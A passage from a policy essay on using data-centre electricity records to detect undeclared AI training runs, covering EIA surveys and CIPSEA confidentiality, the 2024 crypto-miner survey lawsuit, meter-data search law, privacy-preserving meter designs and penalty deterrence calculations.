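Such agreements are reasonable while a company is still comparing sites, since a leak could raise the price of land. They are much harder to justify once the company has applied for a permit or a grid connection. The AI Now Institute's *Oversight*, a list of policy proposals, recommends banning non-disclosure agreements in utility proceedings or denying preferential rates to companies that use them. The Data Center Oversight Act would only require companies to disclose whether they had signed any with public officials, according to *New bill would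 force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). Regardless of those proposals, the law that creates a register should override any private contract that would stop a landlord, cloud provider or utility from answering the regulator.

Publishing the figures would also let outsiders check companies' promises. In March 2026, seven technology companies pledged to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centres need. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Senator Josh Hawley asked the EIA to collect hourly, annual and peak consumption, along with the prices data centres pay, and to make the information public. Under its proposed survey, the EIA would publish only aggregates, so outsiders could not use them to tell whether any one company had kept its promise.

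Some owners conceal the locations of planned sites for security reasons. Their strongest argument is that disclosure could endanger the grid as well as the buildings. In the Virginia incident, 60 data centres dropped 1,500 MW of demand by accident, and a public file with each site's substation, protection settings and current load would help an attacker cause such a drop deliberately. But a 100 MW building is hard to hide, and publishing its address and last year's consumption would tell an attacker little new. It seems sensible to publish those two facts and keep the electrical details secret. The regulator's database would also need good protection, because a single break-in could expose every operator.

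### Statistical and regulatory collection

An agency can collect the same number for statistical or regulatory purposes. Statistical collection combines many companies' answers to describe an industry, while regulatory collection uses one company's answer to make a decision about that company, such as whether to inspect or fine it. The EIA's proposed survey is statistical. Voltgrid News reports that the agency would publish the results under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA).

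CIPSEA, which is in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, rules out almost all enforcement. When an agency collects data under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistics, its staff may use the data only for statistics and need the respondent's informed consent to disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose. Those other purposes include regulation, law enforcement and release under the Freedom of Information Act. Another clause stops the EIA from disclosing such data for those purposes under older energy laws. An employee who deliberately leaks the data faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

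Suppose a company declares 657 GWh to an AI regulator but tells the EIA that the same site used 720 GWh. The 63 GWh difference is enough for a large undeclared training run. An EIA statistician who noticed the discrepancy would not be allowed to tell the regulator.

As a narrow exception to confidentiality, the EIA may pass a response to law enforcement so that prosecutors can charge the company with giving false statistical information. A company hiding a training run would therefore be safest telling the EIA the truth, because prosecutors could use a false answer against it but not a true one.

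Congress had good reason to protect survey answers, because companies are more likely to answer fully if they trust the government not to use the answers against them. If the answers could lead to fines, companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to lie, and the national statistics would become less accurate.

A register meant to catch undeclared training therefore needs its own legal basis. CIPSEA lets a statistical agency collect data for other purposes, provided it keeps the data clearly separate and tells the public beforehand. The EIA could run both the survey and the register, but it seems better to give the register to another agency, because companies might be less candid in the survey if the agency running it also issued fines.

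The survey could still help the regulator indirectly. If operators declared 10 TWh less than the EIA's published total for the same kinds of site, the regulator would know that some declarations were missing or too low, but not which ones. Regional totals would narrow the search, but statisticians normally withhold totals that would expose an individual company's consumption. In a state with only two operators, for example, each could subtract its own consumption from the total to find the other's.

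### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

An agency with clear authority to demand data can still lose the data by collecting it the wrong way. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, a wide range that only better data could narrow. In 2022, the environmental law group Earthjustice had urged the agency to collect such data, according to the group's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use*. A 1974 law lets the EIA demand information from major energy users. The agency made the new survey mandatory, and its documents warned of civil penalties and criminal fines.

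Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed survey, accept comments for 60 days and then get approval from the White House's budget office. The EIA applied to use a faster route for emergencies on 24 January 2024. It argued that the price of Bitcoin had risen by 50% in three months, which could encourage more mining while cold weather was already straining the grid. But the EIA admitted in its request that "we cannot quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm", as Earthjustice reports. The budget office approved the survey two days later.

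Rowe's (2024) *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* reports that the survey covered 82 mining companies. The first answers were due on 23 February, and the day before, the mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued. According to a summary by their lawyers, NCLA's *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al*, they argued that the EIA had not shown that the normal process would lead to public harm. They also disputed the argument about cold weather, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) quotes their claim that miners are among the first customers to cut their power use in a cold snap. And they objected to handing over business secrets that, according to the Texas Blockchain Council (2024), the government had promised to publish.

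On 23 February, Judge Alan Albright temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the companies would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable injury" (Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Group Wins Pause on Energy Use Data Disclosure to DOE* (2024)). The companies had cited unrecoverable compliance costs, the threat of prosecution and the loss of confidentiality.

The EIA withdrew the survey three days later and settled on 1 March. In the *Notice of Agreement* (2024), it promised to destroy every answer it had received and any that arrived later. It also agreed to publish a new notice, accept comments for 60 days and use the normal process if it still wanted a survey. The government paid $2,199.45 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs. (Baker McKenzie says the plaintiffs paid, but the agreement clearly says the opposite.)

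The court never decided whether the survey was lawful, and the EIA kept its power to survey miners. The EIA's mistake was procedural, and making an emergency request did not save time. Five weeks after the request, the EIA had to destroy the survey data. If it had published an ordinary notice on 24 January instead, the comment period would have ended in late March.

The EIA has moved more slowly with data centres, starting with voluntary pilots and using the normal approval process for the national survey. An AI regulator should also get its forms approved well before it needs them. If it relied on the emergency route when a worrying training run was a few weeks away, a court could block the survey until the run was over.

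### Searching electricity records

To find sites that never registered, a regulator would need meter data about customers who have filed nothing, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Such a search can flag innocent customers. For more than a decade, Sacramento's municipal utility searched its records for signs of cannabis growing and gave police lists of customers. Parshall reports a threshold of 3.8 kW on average, or about 2,800 kWh a month, which a large house with electric heating and an electric car can use.

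The Asian American Liberation Network, a community group, and a customer of the utility sued in 2022. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, represented them. In late 2025 a Sacramento County judge ruled that the programme broke a California law that requires utilities to keep customers' usage confidential. The law has an exception for ongoing investigations, but the judge held that police were not conducting one when they regularly asked for data on whole postcodes without any report of a crime. The judge rejected a separate claim that the searches violated the state constitution.

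The US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and courts protect homes more strongly than businesses. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house to look for the heat of cannabis lamps.

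In a 2018 case from Naperville, Illinois, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to smart meters. It held that the city utility carried out a search when it read home meters every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because the utility used the readings to run the grid, but warned that its answer might change if police could get the data more easily.

Businesses also have some protection from searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but that they can get an administrative warrant without evidence against the business by showing that they chose it under a neutral plan. Such warrants could probably cover the random inspections in Parshall's study.

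An AI regulator has little reason to search homes, since even a 16-chip site would be too large for an ordinary home. The law could limit searches to business accounts with large, unusually steady loads. It could also require the utility to compare those accounts with the register and pass on only the ones that were missing, so the regulator would never see anyone else's data. With an explicit law, the regulator would not have to rely, as the police did in Sacramento, on an exception meant for investigations, though a court could still find the search too broad.

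### Designs that limit exposure

| Design | Who sees the detailed figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Each user sees only the lines it needs | Every extra user could leak something |
| Delayed publication | The regulator now, the public later | The public may get the figures too late to act |
| Independent auditors | Auditors, who report their findings to the regulator | Auditors may favour whoever pays them |
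| Meters that report only test results | Nobody, unless a test fails | Both sides have to trust the meter and the test |

With tiered access, a grid operator could see the sample site's peak load and generators, residents could see the yearly total and the turbines' emissions, and only AI inspectors could see the training run. The EIA already gives outside researchers limited access to confidential data, and EIA (2025) describes a standard application process for them. Anyone who works with the data at EIA headquarters must complete confidentiality training, and their employer must sign an agreement, according to PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data* (2025).

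Delayed publication works because commercial secrets lose their value over time. Training runs last months at most, so competitors would learn little from a schedule published two years late. Some figures should be published sooner. A resident who wants to object to a gas turbine, for example, needs the figures before the agency issues the permit.

An auditor could read the job logs and server meters on site, then tell the regulator only whether each line of the declaration was within its tolerance. Operators would probably prefer this to handing over the logs. But if an operator chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee it charges all operators.

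A meter that reports only test results would reveal the least. It could work like this:

1. The regulator and the operator agree on a test, such as CUSUM or the search for a training line.
2. A sealed meter takes the readings, stores them and runs the test.
3. Each day it sends the regulator a signed message that says either "pass" or "query".
4. The message includes a hash, a short code calculated from the readings. If anyone altered the stored readings later, they would no longer match the code.
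5. After a "query", an inspector can open the stored readings and check them against the code.

A meter that takes 20 readings a second would store about 630 million a year but send only 365 results. Nobody would be looking at the raw data, so if the test failed silently, as one version of Kimpson's monitor did, the meter would still send a "pass" every day. Inspectors would therefore have to check it from time to time by having the site run some known training.

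Tiered access and delayed publication seem the best place to start because they need only rules and a secure database. Sealed meters need new hardware that both sides have examined, and they will be more useful once researchers have tried the tests at real sites.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that hides a training run may gain by avoiding a delay or a limit. Call this gain G, the penalty F and the probability of being caught p. If a company that is caught loses the gain and also pays the penalty, its average profit from evasion is:

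(1 − p) × G − p × F

Evasion pays only if this is above zero, which means:

p < G ÷ (G + F)

Suppose the gain is $50 million.

| Penalty | Evasion pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 99.8% |
| $5 million | 91% |
| $50 million | 50% |
| $450 million | 10% |

A regulator that catches one evader in ten therefore needs a penalty of at least nine times the gain. The AI Now Institute is right that nominal fines mean nothing to the largest operators, and a fine that grows each day works better. At the Data Center Oversight Act's maximum of $1 million a day, the fine for the sample site's 97-day run would be $97 million, and evasion would pay only if the chance of being caught was below 34%.

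Fines deter violations only if someone checks for them. Phoenix, Arizona, requires developers to obtain a letter in which the utility agrees to supply the site. According to the AI Now Institute, the city has no way to enforce the terms once the data centre is running, so the probability of a penalty is close to zero. The institute wants operators to publish each data centre's electricity use every month and report whether it exceeds the capacity in the letter. This would be much like comparing metered use with a declaration.

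The formula also assumes that the company loses its gain when it is caught. If it pays the fine but keeps the model, evasion is profitable on average whenever p is below G ÷ F. With a gain and a penalty of $50 million each, the company would expect to profit unless it was certain to be caught. The regulator therefore needs the power to stop a company from using or selling a model it trained illegally.

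Deterrence depends on the chance of a penalty, which is lower than the chance of an alarm. If meters flag 80% of undeclared runs and the regulator can prove half of those cases, the chance of a penalty is only 40%. A $50 million penalty would no longer be enough. Slow courts, as in the unresolved case over xAI's turbines in Mississippi, weaken deterrence further.

For the most valuable models, fines may not work. If the gain were $5 billion and the chance of detection were 10%, the fine would have to be $45 billion to deter a violation, which few companies could pay. The regulator would need other sanctions, such as confiscating chips or prosecuting the managers responsible.

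Penalties this large should apply only to deliberate concealment. If an honest forecasting error could cost an operator $450 million, operators would overstate their planned energy use to be safe. A late or inaccurate filing could instead carry a modest fine that rises if the operator ignores the regulator's questions.
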